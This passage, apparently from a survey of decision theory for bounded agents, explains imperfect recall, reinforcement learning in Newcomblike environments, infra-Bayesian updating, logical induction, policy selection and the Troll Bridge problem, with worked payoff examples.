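The last of these is her best policy, and the middle one is her worst. The worst policy passes because the test depends only on the slope of the ex ante value, which is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. If Dorothea expects to cooperate 36% of the time, both actions look equally good to her, so she sees no reason to change.

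An agent that chooses step by step can therefore have no reason to depart from the best policy and still be unable to find it. Aumann and colleagues say that a forgetful agent has to coordinate its choices at the planning stage, before it sets out. An agent that never had a planning stage could still imagine one and compare the ratifiable policies from there, but it would then be choosing a whole policy rather than choosing step by step.

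Comparing policies in this way can be very hard. Backward induction no longer works, and the same probability may apply several times on one path, which is why the driver's value contains *p*². *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) proves that these problems are equivalent to maximising a polynomial whose variables are the probabilities of the actions. Even deciding whether some policy reaches a given value or all policies fall short of it by a small fixed margin is NP-complete. Computer scientists know of no efficient method that solves every problem of that kind, and most doubt that one exists.

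Ratifiable policies are easier to find than ex ante optimal ones. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, study Briggs's two pairings as alternatives to ex ante optimality. According to *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, the causal pairing is especially suited to standard optimisation algorithms, which can improve a policy by small steps until no further step helps. *Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that a policy that passes the causal test always exists, even with several players, and Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, had proved similar results for several versions of the test. But a larger change might still improve the policy when no small step does, so a forgetful agent with limited computing power may have to accept a policy that is merely ratifiable,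 with no assurance that it is close to the best.

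## Learning when the environment responds to the policy

Dorothea, the twin in the last section, could work out her best policy because she knew how her sister's behaviour depended on it. An agent that has to learn this dependence sees only which actions it took and what rewards followed. If it credits each reward to the action just before it, it may overlook how its policy affected that reward.

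*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the danger with an example about self-driving cars. A company lets each car choose at random every morning between a careful and an aggressive style, and other drivers can't tell which it has chosen. Careful days bring fewer accidents and only slightly longer trips, so the company makes all its cars careful. Other drivers then learn that these cars never take risks and start cutting them off. Trips become much longer, and some of the gain in safety disappears. The experiment correctly measured how careful driving works when other drivers think the car might be aggressive, but the company needed to know how it works when they know the car is always careful.

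### Newcomblike decision processes

Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn from rewards. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. In a Newcomblike decision process, these probabilities also depend on the agent's policy, which here means the probability that it chooses each action in each state. This violates condition 2, under which an instruction for one situation has no effect elsewhere. Bell and colleagues think that most real problems are only partly Newcomblike. For example, most of what happens around a car depends on what the car does, not on its reputation.

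Their version of Newcomb's problem is a bandit, meaning a problem with a single state that the agent faces again and again. Let *p* be the probability with which the agent's policy takes one box. Taking one box pays 10 with probability *p* and otherwise 0. Taking two boxes pays 15 with probability *p* and otherwise 5. The expected rewards are therefore

One box: q₁ = 10p

Two boxes: q₂ = 5 + 10p

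and the policy as a whole is worth

V(p) = p · 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

Under every policy, taking two boxes yields 5 more than taking one. But the value of the policy rises with *p*, the probability of taking one box, from 5 for an agent that always takes two boxes to 10 for an agent that always takes one.

Many learning programs keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the total reward to expect after taking a given action in a given state. In the method known as Q-learning, the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, receives reward *r*, arrives in state *s′* and revises its estimate:

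Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′))

Here α is the learning rate and γ is the weight on future rewards. In a bandit there is no future term, so an action's Q-value is a running average of the rewards it has produced. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest Q-value, except that with a small probability ε it tries another. A softmax learner gives every action some probability, with more for actions that have higher Q-values. The temperature controls how even these probabilities are. Both kinds of learner usually explore less over time.

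In an ordinary decision process, the value of the best policy in a state equals the value of the best action there, if the agent follows the best policy afterwards. This is the Bellman equation, and backward induction relies on it. The equation fails in the Newcomb bandit. The best policy always takes one box and is worth 10, yet under that policy the best action is to take two boxes, which would pay 15. If the agent regularly took two boxes, it would have a different policy, and taking two boxes would no longer pay 15.

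### Why a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy

Suppose a learner's policy converges to a policy π, its Q-values become correct for π, and it comes to choose the action with the highest Q-value almost all the time. If π gave some probability to an action that is worse than another under π, the Q-values would eventually reflect the difference, and the learner would move away from π. So every action that π takes must be best given π, which makes π ratifiable. Bell and colleagues prove this, and show that Q-learning and two similar methods arrive at correct Q-values if the agent keeps trying every action, its learning rates are suitable, and the environment responds continuously to the policy.

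In the Newcomb bandit, always taking two boxes is the only ratifiable policy, so a learner of this kind can settle only on that policy, which earns half the achievable reward.

If the learner stops exploring, its estimates only have to be right for the actions it still takes, and those actions must be equally good. Every deterministic policy meets this weaker requirement. An agent that never takes two boxes can keep taking one forever, because it never finds out about the extra 5. Some optimal policies fail even this requirement. Suppose that action 1 always pays 1 more than action 2, and that both payoffs are reduced by 100(p − ½)² when the agent takes action 1 with probability *p*. The best policy takes action 1 with probability 0.505, but the two actions still differ by 1, so a learner at that policy would drift away from it.

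Ratifiability does better in Death in Damascus, a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in the 1970s. Death has predicted whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and has gone there to meet it. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death draws the city from the same probabilities as the agent, who gets 10 for escaping and 0 for dying. If the agent stays in Damascus with probability *p*, staying is worth 10(1 − *p*) and fleeing is worth 10*p*. These are equal only when *p* = ½, so that is the only ratifiable policy. It is also the best policy, with a value of 5, while choosing either city for certain is worth 0. Similarly, in any zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a ratifiable policy gives the agent the highest payoff it can guarantee itself, provided the opponent sees the agent's policy and responds as well as possible.

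There may also be several ratifiable policies, as in Piccione and Rubinstein's example of the agent that goes left or right twice. If two copies of an agent play for the same payoffs, always going right and always going left are both ratifiable. Going right with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable, although its expected payoff is only 2/3.

Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the agent's probabilities. Each policy has a set of best responses, which are the policies that use only actions that are best under it. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that some policy belongs to its own set, which makes it ratifiable. Without continuity, there may be no ratifiable policy. Suppose Death goes to Damascus if the agent is at least 50% likely to stay there, and otherwise to Aleppo. An agent that is at least 50% likely to stay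 would rather flee, and one that is less likely to stay would rather stay, so no policy is ratifiable. Bell and colleagues think continuity is realistic in many cases. A predictor that has the agent's program may be unable to read exact probabilities from it, but can estimate them by running the program many times. A slight change in the probabilities then changes the predictor's behavior only slightly.

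### Learners that never settle

A learner may never reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. An ε-greedy learner always strongly favours one action, so it can't mix evenly between Damascus and Aleppo. With exploration at 1%, it escapes only about 2% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.2, while mixing evenly would earn 5. The city it favours keeps changing, so over the years it might spend half its days in each. Its average reward stays low anyway, because Death responds to each day's policy and not to the long-run average.

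A softmax learner can approach an even mixture. Bell and colleagues tested whether it can also learn an uneven one, using an asymmetric version of Death in Damascus in which dying in Aleppo still pays 5. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, which earns 20/3 on average. Always going to Aleppo pays only 5. They varied how quickly the learner's temperature fell and ran at least 20,000 simulations for each rate, counting a run as successful if the learner's Q-value for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds. The learner reliably found the right mixture if its temperature fell slowly enough.

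Lowering a softmax learner's temperature slowly doesn't always make it converge. In a bandit that Bell and colleagues call the Repellor Problem, three actions are arranged in a circle. The expected reward of each action is the probability of the next one in the circle, plus a bonus. The bonus is proportional to the action's own probability, and the agent gets it only while all three probabilities are above 1/4. Only the even mixture is ratifiable, so it is the only policy the learner could converge to. But if the learner plays one action slightly more often than the others, the bonus makes that action look better, and the learner plays it more often still. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner whose temperature falls to zero while it keeps exploring will almost surely never converge here.

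Bell and colleagues suspect the same of a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the agent. In simulations, both kinds of learner kept changing their favourite move. The ε-greedy learners went through longer and longer phases of rock, paper and scissors. Bell and colleagues have not proved that this continues forever.

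For these learners, failing to converge is a disaster in Damascus, but here it is much better than converging. The agent is as likely to win as to lose, so its policy is worth −9 times the probability of winning. Always playing rock always leads to a draw and is worth 0, but it isn't ratifiable, because paper would beat the opponent's rock. The only ratifiable policy is to play all three moves equally often, which is worth −3, the lowest value of any policy. An ε-greedy learner that explores 1% of the time plays the move it currently rates highest in nearly every round, so it nearly always draws and averages about −0.09.

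### When the exploring happens

The rewards a learner gets from an action depend on its policy when it takes the action. In the Newcomb bandit, taking two boxes usually yields 15 for an agent that rarely does so and 5 for one that usually does. A learner that starts by choosing each option half the time gets an average of 5 from one box and 10 from two. If it then shifts towards two boxes, both averages fall, but the gap stays at 5, so its observations give it no reason to shift back.

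An ε-greedy learner can behave differently. Suppose it keeps a plain average of the rewards from each action and rarely explores, and ignore the small chance that the predictor expects the rarer action. If it starts out taking two boxes, it gets 5 each time. Whenever it tries one box it gets nothing, so it stays with two. If it starts out taking one box, it gets 10 each time. The first time it tries two boxes it gets 15, so it switches. The predictor then expects two boxes, and the learner gets 5 in each of the next two rounds. Its average for two boxes falls to about 8.3, and it goes back to one box. Later trials of two boxes raise that average again, and each time another round or two at 5 brings it back down. If the learner explores less and less, it ends up taking one box in almost every round, although its policy never settles.

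The theorem about ratifiable policies therefore implies only that a learner that values actions can't settle on one box. It may still take one box nearly all the time. Another theorem by Bell and colleagues, which allows for this, concerns actions that an ε-greedy learner keeps trying but that take up a vanishing share of its time. If the learner explores from its usual policies, such an action must either look no better than the usual actions from at least one of those policies, or be worse than them once the learner adopts it as a policy. Taking two boxes meets the second condition. If the learner explores mostly under unusual policies, the theorem rules out much less, because the learner never finds out what reward the action would bring under its usual ones.

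### Valuing policies instead of actions

The car company could avoid its mistake by comparing policies. For a year, it could make all its cars careful in one city and aggressive in another, let other drivers get used to them, and then compare the results. Similarly, a learner can record the average reward under each policy. In the Newcomb bandit, it would record 10 for always taking one box and 5 for always taking two.

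Economists had already studied a version of this in which evolution selects among policies. *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (Albert and Heiner, 2001) matches players at random with predictors who can observe their type. One type accounts for its own predictability when calculating expected utilities and takes one box, while the other ignores it and takes two. Evolution favours the one-boxers because the predictors respond to a player's type, and whether a type spreads depends on its overall success.

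*Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) considers a learner that meets a series of Newcomblike problems and always takes the action that high rewards have followed in similar problems. Such a learner ends up following EDT, which takes one box. This is compatible with the results of Bell and colleagues, whose learners also repeat what has worked, because what a learner discovers depends on what the predictor predicts. If the predictor predicts each individual choice with 99% accuracy, the opaque box is full in 99% of the rounds in which the agent takes one box, and even a learner that assigns values to actions will discover this. Bell and colleagues point out that this version is an ordinary Markov decision process. In their own version, the predictor knows only the agent's probabilities. Once the policy is fixed, the action drawn from it is no further evidence about the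 boxes. The policy is still evidence, so EDT still favours one box when applied to policies, but a learner can discover this only if it keeps track of which policy it was following.

The drawback is that this takes a lot of data. With ten states and two actions in each, there are 20 action values to learn but 1,024 deterministic policies, and many more that randomise. A learner that estimates action values can also use each trial of an action to evaluate every policy that might take it, whereas a learner that evaluates policies separately learns about one at a time. The second learner must also keep using each policy long enough for others to notice, much as the players in Arora and colleagues' online games had to repeat an action in blocks. Some researchers have trained neural networks to predict a policy's value from its description, so that experience with one policy helps in judging similar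 ones. Bell and colleagues think this could in principle avoid the failures they describe, but they don't know how practical it will be.

Few problems need the full list. If most of the environment doesn't respond to the agent's policy, a learner could value actions as usual and compare policies only on the few features that others respond to, such as how readily a car gives way. But someone would have to know which features those are, and the company in the example didn't.

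### Agents that predict their own actions

A learner can also learn about the connection between its policy and the environment by predicting its own behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops agents that do this. Each of their hypotheses is a "universe", which specifies what the agent will do and how everything else will respond. The agents use the action-evidential theory of Everitt and colleagues, so an action they consider can be evidence about which universe they are in.

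The main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents that don't know they are identical. Each earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. The agents care only about the current round, so they have no reason to build a reputation. Each initially assigns probability α to the other having exactly the same policy, and probability 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior over deterministic policies.

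Let *c* be an agent's current probability that the other is a copy. If the other is a copy, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. If it isn't, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other does. Considering an action doesn't change *c*, because both hypotheses make that action equally likely. The advantage of cooperating is therefore

c · 1 − (1 − c) · 1 = 2c − 1

and the agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

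Both agents begin by defecting if α is below one half, but each round in which they do the same thing is evidence that they are copies. Let *m* be the prior probability that a policy would defect in every round so far, against an opponent who does the same. After those rounds,

c = α / (α + (1 − α) · m)

If α is 0.1 and *m* halves in each of the first few rounds, *c* is 0.47 after three rounds and 0.64 after four, so the agents defect four times and then cooperate forever. They start cooperating only if the prior doesn't put too much weight on policies that always defect. If *m* levels off above 1/9, an agent with α = 0.1 never becomes confident enough to cooperate.

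A learner of Bell and colleagues' kind could never settle on cooperating here. In a symmetric game against a copy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by changing its policy alone, and the only Nash equilibrium of a single prisoner's dilemma is for both to defect. The self-predicting agents, by contrast, continue cooperating once they start, because each believes that if it defected, the other would too, and neither ever tests this belief. If one defected through a random slip that the other didn't share, it would collect 3 while the other cooperated, and it could no longer believe that the two would always act alike. The cooperation in this example therefore depends on the agents being deterministic and not exploring.

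*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves a more general result about agents that repeatedly play the same game and see each other's moves. If each agent gives some probability to the true universe, including its own policy, its predictions of what will actually happen become accurate, and its policy is a best response to its beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. Giving the true universe some probability is a version of the grain of truth that Kim and Lee's agent needed, and the paper constructs an idealised predictor that does this. The paper also offers a reason for starting with a fairly high α. A prior that favours simple hypotheses gives more weight to a universe with two identical agents than to one with two different agents, because the first takes less information to describe.

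### Hypotheses judged by their worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, relaxes the demanding requirement that one of an agent's hypotheses describe the whole world, including the agent itself. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, which can specify the parts of the world that the agent understands and leave the rest open. The agent judges each policy by the distribution in the set under which that policy does worst, and chooses the policy whose worst case is best. It doesn't assign probabilities to the distributions within the set.

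Such an agent has no single prior, so it fails condition 1 and may later prefer to depart from its own plan. For example, in a version of Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins a prize worth 1. If it isn't, the agent is told so and must bet on red or black. It wins the same prize if it guesses right.

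Before the draw, planning to bet on black is worth exactly 2/3, because the agent wins with any of the 60 balls that aren't red. Planning to bet on red might be worth only 1/3, since there may be no yellow balls. The agent therefore plans to bet on black. It then learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it updates each distribution in the ordinary way, a bet on black might have no chance of winning, because the other 60 balls might all have been yellow. Red still wins at least a third of the time, so the agent abandons its plan and bets on red, even though its tastes haven't changed and the plan already allowed for what it learned.

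The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping a record of the value that lay in the possibilities the agent has ruled out. Each member of the set becomes a pair (*m*, *b*), where *m* gives weights to outcomes and *b* is a fixed amount. Its value for a policy is the weighted sum of the rewards, plus *b*. At the start *m* is an ordinary probability distribution and *b* is zero. When the agent observes something, it deletes the outcomes that the observation excludes and adds to *b* what they would have contributed:

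b → b + Σ m(x) · u(x), summed over the excluded outcomes x

Ordinary updating would scale up the remaining weights separately for each member of the set, but the agent doesn't. It may rescale the whole set at the end, though it doesn't need to in the urn example.

If there were no yellow balls, learning that the ball isn't yellow excludes nothing, so *b* stays at zero. Betting on black is then worth 2/3 and betting on red 1/3. If there were 60 yellow balls, the agent has lost a two-thirds chance of winning the prize, so *b* becomes 2/3. Betting on black adds nothing to this, while betting on red adds 1/3. The worst cases are:

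| When and how the agent compares the bets | Black | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| After "not yellow", with ordinary updating | 0 | 1/3 |
| After "not yellow", keeping the excluded value | 2/3 | 1/3 |

With the new rule, the agent still wants to bet on black when the time comes, but its bet now depends on a prize it can no longer win. If yellow had paid nothing, the agent would have planned to bet on red and then done so, even though it would have faced the same ball and the same two bets. This violates Gustafsson's principle of decision-tree separability. Machina's mother, who refuses to toss the coin again because her child has already had a fair chance, would find it natural. The rule lets the agent decide step by step and still follow the policy it would have chosen as a whole, because it keeps using the earlier comparison. It could also make an agent pay in counterfactual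 mugging, if *b* included the $10,000 that only a payer would have received on heads.

### Learning with sets of distributions

An agent that expects the worst can still learn which constraints hold in the world. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) describes a robot that works among objects and people. The robot can learn fairly exact probabilities for how objects move, but it may learn only a range of probabilities for how people act, because they may react to its past behaviour in ways that are hard to predict.

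In their model, a hypothesis M assigns to each action a set of distributions over what the agent will observe. It is true if the environment always stays within those sets, however it chooses among them. Several hypotheses can be true at once, some more informative than others. Let f(a) be the worst expected reward of action *a* under M. The regret over T rounds is the largest possible value of

T · max over a of f(a) − E[total reward]

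where the environment may do anything that M allows. An agent with low regret for every hypothesis earns, on average, nearly as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. Appel and Kosoy don't compare it with the best action in hindsight, because in some problems of this type that regret must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

The learning algorithm handles problems with several steps by treating a complete policy for one episode as a single action, and everything that happens in the episode as a single observation. This applies the old reduction of a sequential problem to a one-shot decision. Because each hypothesis assigns outcomes to a whole policy, a hypothesis could also describe an environment that responds to the policy.

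For problems with a fixed number of states and actions, the algorithm's regret grows like the square root of the number of episodes, while the previous best bound grew like the two-thirds power. Halving the average regret per episode therefore takes about four times as many episodes instead of eight. However, the algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and the paper leaves open whether an efficient one could match its regret.

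The approach weakens the realizability assumption but doesn't remove it, since at least one useful hypothesis still has to be true. It also does little about traps, where one mistake could ruin everything that follows. A true hypothesis must hold after every history, so the reward it guarantees in the next round can't depend on what the agent did earlier. In a world with traps, only very pessimistic hypotheses are true, and an agent can satisfy those while earning very little.

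### An infra-Bayesian agent in practice

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent. It handles only bandits and similar problems with a single state. When each of its sets has one member, it behaves exactly like a Bayesian learner.

They tested it on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The predictor has accuracy *r*, and reads the probability *p* with which the agent takes one box. It predicts one box with probability p(2r − 1) + (1 − r), so the agent's policy is worth

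V(p) = 10 · [p(2r − 1) + (1 − r)] + (1 − p)

This rises with *p* whenever 20*r* is greater than 11, so taking one box is best if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. The agent chose the best policy at every level of accuracy. But Aryal and colleagues had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no unknowns to be pessimistic about. It did well because it compared policies instead of actions, and any agent that did so with the same information would have made the same choice. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an infra-Bayesian agent can overcome the difficulty with learning that Bell and colleagues found.

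In another test, one arm of a bandit pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change at every step. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, and would do so even if the first arm had paid more for a long time. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an adversary might be making the first arm look attractive. They compare the agent with Bayesians who are certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

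Their trap bandit does involve learning. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Safe worlds have only these rewards. In risky worlds, each pull of the 0.7 arm also carries a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is which, but none to whether the world is risky.

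When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe in 4% of runs. A Bayesian agent with a prior of only 1% on risky worlds had a catastrophe in 65% of runs, while one with the correct prior of 99% did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. Thompson sampling hardly helped the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior, which still had a catastrophe in 64.5% of runs.

The Bayesian's prior had to be very wrong for this to happen. The reported regrets imply that the better-paying arm had a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull in a risky world, so its expected value there was 0.7 − 10 = −9.3. If an agent gives probability *x* to the world being risky, that arm is worth 0.7 − 10*x* to it, compared with 0.3 for the other, so it should avoid the better-paying arm whenever *x* is above 4%. A Bayesian who put this probability at 10% would have been about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian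 agent.

When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian with the correct prior. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent must have pulled it about 99 times in a typical run, which the figures imply lasted 100 rounds. The medians don't reflect rare catastrophes, which occurred in 1.5% of the Bayesian's runs and none of the infra-Bayesian agent's. At a loss of 1,000 per affected run, catastrophes add about 15 to the Bayesian's average loss, which is still well below what the infra-Bayesian agent lost through caution.

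## Choosing a policy before the reasoning is finished

Condition 4 requires an agent to finish its calculation before it first acts. Real agents don't, which is a particular problem for the view that an agent should choose its whole policy by the prior. An agent has to calculate to compare policies, and it learns things by calculating. If it works out what a predictor must have predicted, it is in much the same position as an agent that has looked into Newcomb's opaque box. So a bounded agent can't choose its policy before learning anything, and it can think too much before choosing as well as too little.

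### Uncertainty about calculations

Suppose someone offers a bet on whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. Most people would treat the digit like a coin toss, although the definition of pi determines it. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not yet worked out. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for it. *Logical Induction* (2018), the abstract of a talk, points out that the theory requires probability 1 for every mathematical claim that follows from one's axioms and 0 for every claim they refute, which no computable agent can manage in general.

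Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed an alternative in 2016, called logical induction, which works like a stock market. Each mathematical sentence is a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the share's price is the probability the reasoner assigns to the sentence. The traders are computer programs that run reasonably fast, and a theorem prover keeps producing new proofs. The reasoner must set prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the price of "this digit is a 7" stayed at 15 cents for successive digits far into pi. About one in ten of these digits is a 7, so a trader that always sold the share would make an average of 5 cents per share. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, unless some trader can calculate the digits quickly.

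These guarantees apply only in the long run. Early on, the reasoner's prices can be almost anything.

### When more thinking does harm

Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem from Gary Drescher, is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has less computing power than the agent. The agent can work out what the predictor did, and whatever the prediction was, it then gains an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes. The predictor can't run the agent's whole calculation, but it can reason that such an agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. An agent too slow to work out the prediction might have taken only the opaque box and received $1 million.

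In the logical-coin version of counterfactual mugging, the trillionth digit of pi replaces the coin toss. If the digit is even, the predictor asks for the $100. If it is odd, the predictor rewards agents that would have paid had it been even. Before the agent has worked out the digit, a policy of paying looks best, as it would before a real toss. But an agent that works out that the digit is even before choosing a policy will refuse, because it then sees paying only as a loss of $100.

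With a real coin, an updateless agent can go back to the prior it had before the toss. Garrabrant (2017) points out in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that a logical inductor has no such prior. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes one attempt to supply one. Its agent was uncertain about which logical theory it was in, which differs from being uncertain about the results of computations.

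Garrabrant argues that the problem illustrated by logical coins is common, though the coins themselves may seem contrived. Someone with nothing to hide may refuse to answer a question, even if refusing hurts them socially, so that a refusal would reveal nothing if they did have a secret. A person who considers only the situation they are in has no reason to accept that harm. Poker players face this problem constantly.

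### Choosing how long to think

Wei Dai addressed this difficulty in January 2011, in a message later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. Dai imagines two updateless agents, A and B, playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A must decide within 10¹⁰⁰ steps of computation, and B has vastly more. While B works out the consequences of each option, it is likely to simulate A and discover A's move. B then treats that move as fixed and defects.

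Dai's remedy is for A to turn itself into a program K. K simulates the original A and B, and cooperates only if both turn themselves into K within some time limit. B can now simulate A without harm, because it finds that A will defect unless B also becomes K.

UDT 2 generalises this idea. The agent chooses a program to become and how long to think before becoming it, instead of choosing an output or a map from inputs to outputs. It interrupts its reasoning at intervals and estimates how good it would be to become each possible program now. One of these programs continues the reasoning until the next interruption.

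The timing matters because other agents may respond to how an agent decides as well as to what it decides. In another of Dai's examples, a predictor puts $1 million in each of a million boxes except the one it expects the agent to pick. The predictor can compute for 10¹⁰⁰ steps, and the agent for only 10⁵⁰ steps more than that. The agent should be hard to predict here but easy to predict in Agent Simulates Predictor. Dai was not very happy with UDT 2 and did not work out a precise formulation of it.

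### Policy selection

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, gives a version that is precise enough to analyse. Let Pₙ be the beliefs of a logical inductor at stage *n*, and let f(n) be a much earlier stage, such as the logarithm of *n*. The agent handles the *n*th in a series of problems as follows:

1. It runs the inductor to stage f(n).
2. Using its beliefs at that stage, it estimates how much utility it would get from adopting each program on a list.
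3. It adopts the program with the highest estimate, but occasionally explores by adopting one at random.
4. It runs the inductor on to stage *n*.
5. It gives the later beliefs to the program, which picks an action.

Leaving out exploration, and writing E for the expected value at the early stage,

program = arg max over p of E[U | the agent adopts p]

action = program(Pₙ)

The program is a policy that takes the later beliefs as its observation. An agent that chooses early can still use what it works out later, because one program on the list takes whichever action looks best according to Pₙ.

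The early beliefs may not cover problem *n* individually, because *n* may be too large. If f(n) is the base-10 logarithm rounded down, all the problems from 1,000,000 to 9,999,999 have early stage 6. At that stage, the agent evaluates programs for an unspecified problem in that range. The list of programs must also grow, so that the best one is eventually on it. But if the list grew too fast, most of the estimates would be poor, and the program with the highest estimate would tend to be one the agent had overrated.

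The 5-and-10 problem shows why the agent explores. The agent can take $5 or $10, with no other consequences. If it always takes the $5, it never tests its beliefs about taking the $10. Garrabrant describes a logical inductor in which one trader starts with most of the money and bets that taking the $10 would turn out badly. Those bets are void whenever the agent takes the $5, so the trader never loses and the agent takes the $5 forever. The pseudonymous researcher Diffractor (2018) found a gap in this argument in *Passing Troll Bridge*. Once the theorem prover has shown that taking the $10 brings $10, even a poor trader can bet enormous sums on that result without risk and outweigh the rich trader's bets. Policy selection doesn't depend on which of them is right, because the agent sometimes adopts a program that takes the $10 and observes the result.

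Exploring with single actions would be simpler, but it fails when others predict the agent. Suppose the agent also gets a large reward if a predictor with the same beliefs expects it to take the $5. The predictor can't tell when the agent will explore, so taking the $5 at random doesn't change the prediction. Garrabrant shows that the agent then settles on the $10 and misses the larger reward, much as Bell and colleagues' learners settled on taking both boxes. *Predictable Exploration* describes such random choices as cutting the links that let others predict the agent.

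In Agent Simulates Predictor, policy selection keeps those links. The agent chooses its program at stage f(n), before it has worked out the prediction. The predictor reasons up to a later stage g(n), where f(n) < g(n) < n, so it can work out which program the agent chose and respond to it. The agent therefore learns that the box is full when its program takes only that box, and it adopts such a program. By stage n it could calculate the prediction, but its program doesn't use the result. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident of one-boxing, the agent can earn about $50 more on average with a program that takes both boxes just under 5% of the time.

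The logical coin works the same way. If the digit is too hard to calculate by stage f(n), a program that pays looks better than one that refuses, so the agent later pays.

An agent that selects its policy early will refuse to pay in some problems, such as XOR blackmail. In this problem, a predictor sends a letter asking for money if exactly one of two things is true: a rare disaster is about to strike, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. An EDT agent that has the letter pays, because paying is evidence that there is no disaster. But before any letter arrives, the disaster is equally likely under either policy. An agent that plans to refuse gets the letter only when disaster is coming. The agent chooses this policy because planning to pay would mean getting the letter and losing the money nearly every time.

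Demski extends the method to a sequence of choices by having the agent select one program to make all of them. At each step, the program receives the agent's observations so far and the inductor's current beliefs. The agent is therefore choosing a whole policy, with its thoughts counted among its observations. It can't reconsider its choice of program, although a clever program could use the later beliefs to evaluate other programs and imitate a better one. Demski would have preferred an agent that can keep thinking about which policy to use without coming into conflict with its earlier self.

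### How early to choose

The agent must choose after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns what it would do better to ignore. Suppose its beliefs become sensible at stage 10⁶ and it can calculate the digit of pi by stage 10¹². If f(n) is the square root of *n*, policy selection works for any *n* between 10¹² and 10²⁴. If f(n) is the base-10 logarithm, it doesn't work until *n* has a million digits, and no computer will ever get that far. If the agent could instead calculate the digit by stage 10⁵, no choice of f would work, because the agent would know the digit before its beliefs became sensible.

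Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because it gives no way to choose f. The right f can also depend on details of the problem. In one example, an agent's creator wanted it to plant flowers, and ran its program only after predicting that it would. The agent dislikes planting flowers, but prefers it to never existing. If it chooses its policy before it knows whether it exists, it will plant them. But it may learn that it exists, from its axioms or its first sensations, before it has had time to choose a policy.

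Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent could look for muggings at the very beginning and decide then what to do about them. Demski replied that its initial beliefs wouldn't be good enough to detect them. Richard Ngo later asked why the agent could not use an even earlier stage, f(f(n)), to decide how to use the beliefs at f(n). Martín Soto answered that extra stages give more protection against learning too much, but also give more power to a very early and possibly silly reasoner. Ngo's proposal relies on that reasoner to solve the problem, and it is no better placed to do so.

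### Troll Bridge

Choosing a policy earlier doesn't help with Troll Bridge, a problem based on results by Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 10 for crossing. But if it crosses only because it is exploring, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets 0. Demski sketches an argument that the agent will learn to stay, even though it would do better to cross whenever it isn't exploring.

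The argument relies on Löb's theorem. Suppose a system of proof can show that if it proves some sentence X, then X is true. According to the theorem, the system can then prove X. Here X is the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets 0". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that I have a proof of X by the time I choose my program.
2. Suppose also that I cross.
3. Then either I am exploring or my best program crosses.
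4. But with a proof of X, I expect 0 from crossing and 5 from staying, so my best program stays.
5. So I must be exploring, the troll destroys the bridge, and I get 0.
6. Therefore, if I have a proof of X, X is true.

By Löb's theorem, the agent can now prove X without the supposition in the first step. From then on it stays except when it explores, and when it explores, the troll destroys the bridge. Step 4 requires the agent's beliefs to be nearly consistent, so the argument works only from some late stage onward. A slower f delays that stage but doesn't prevent it.

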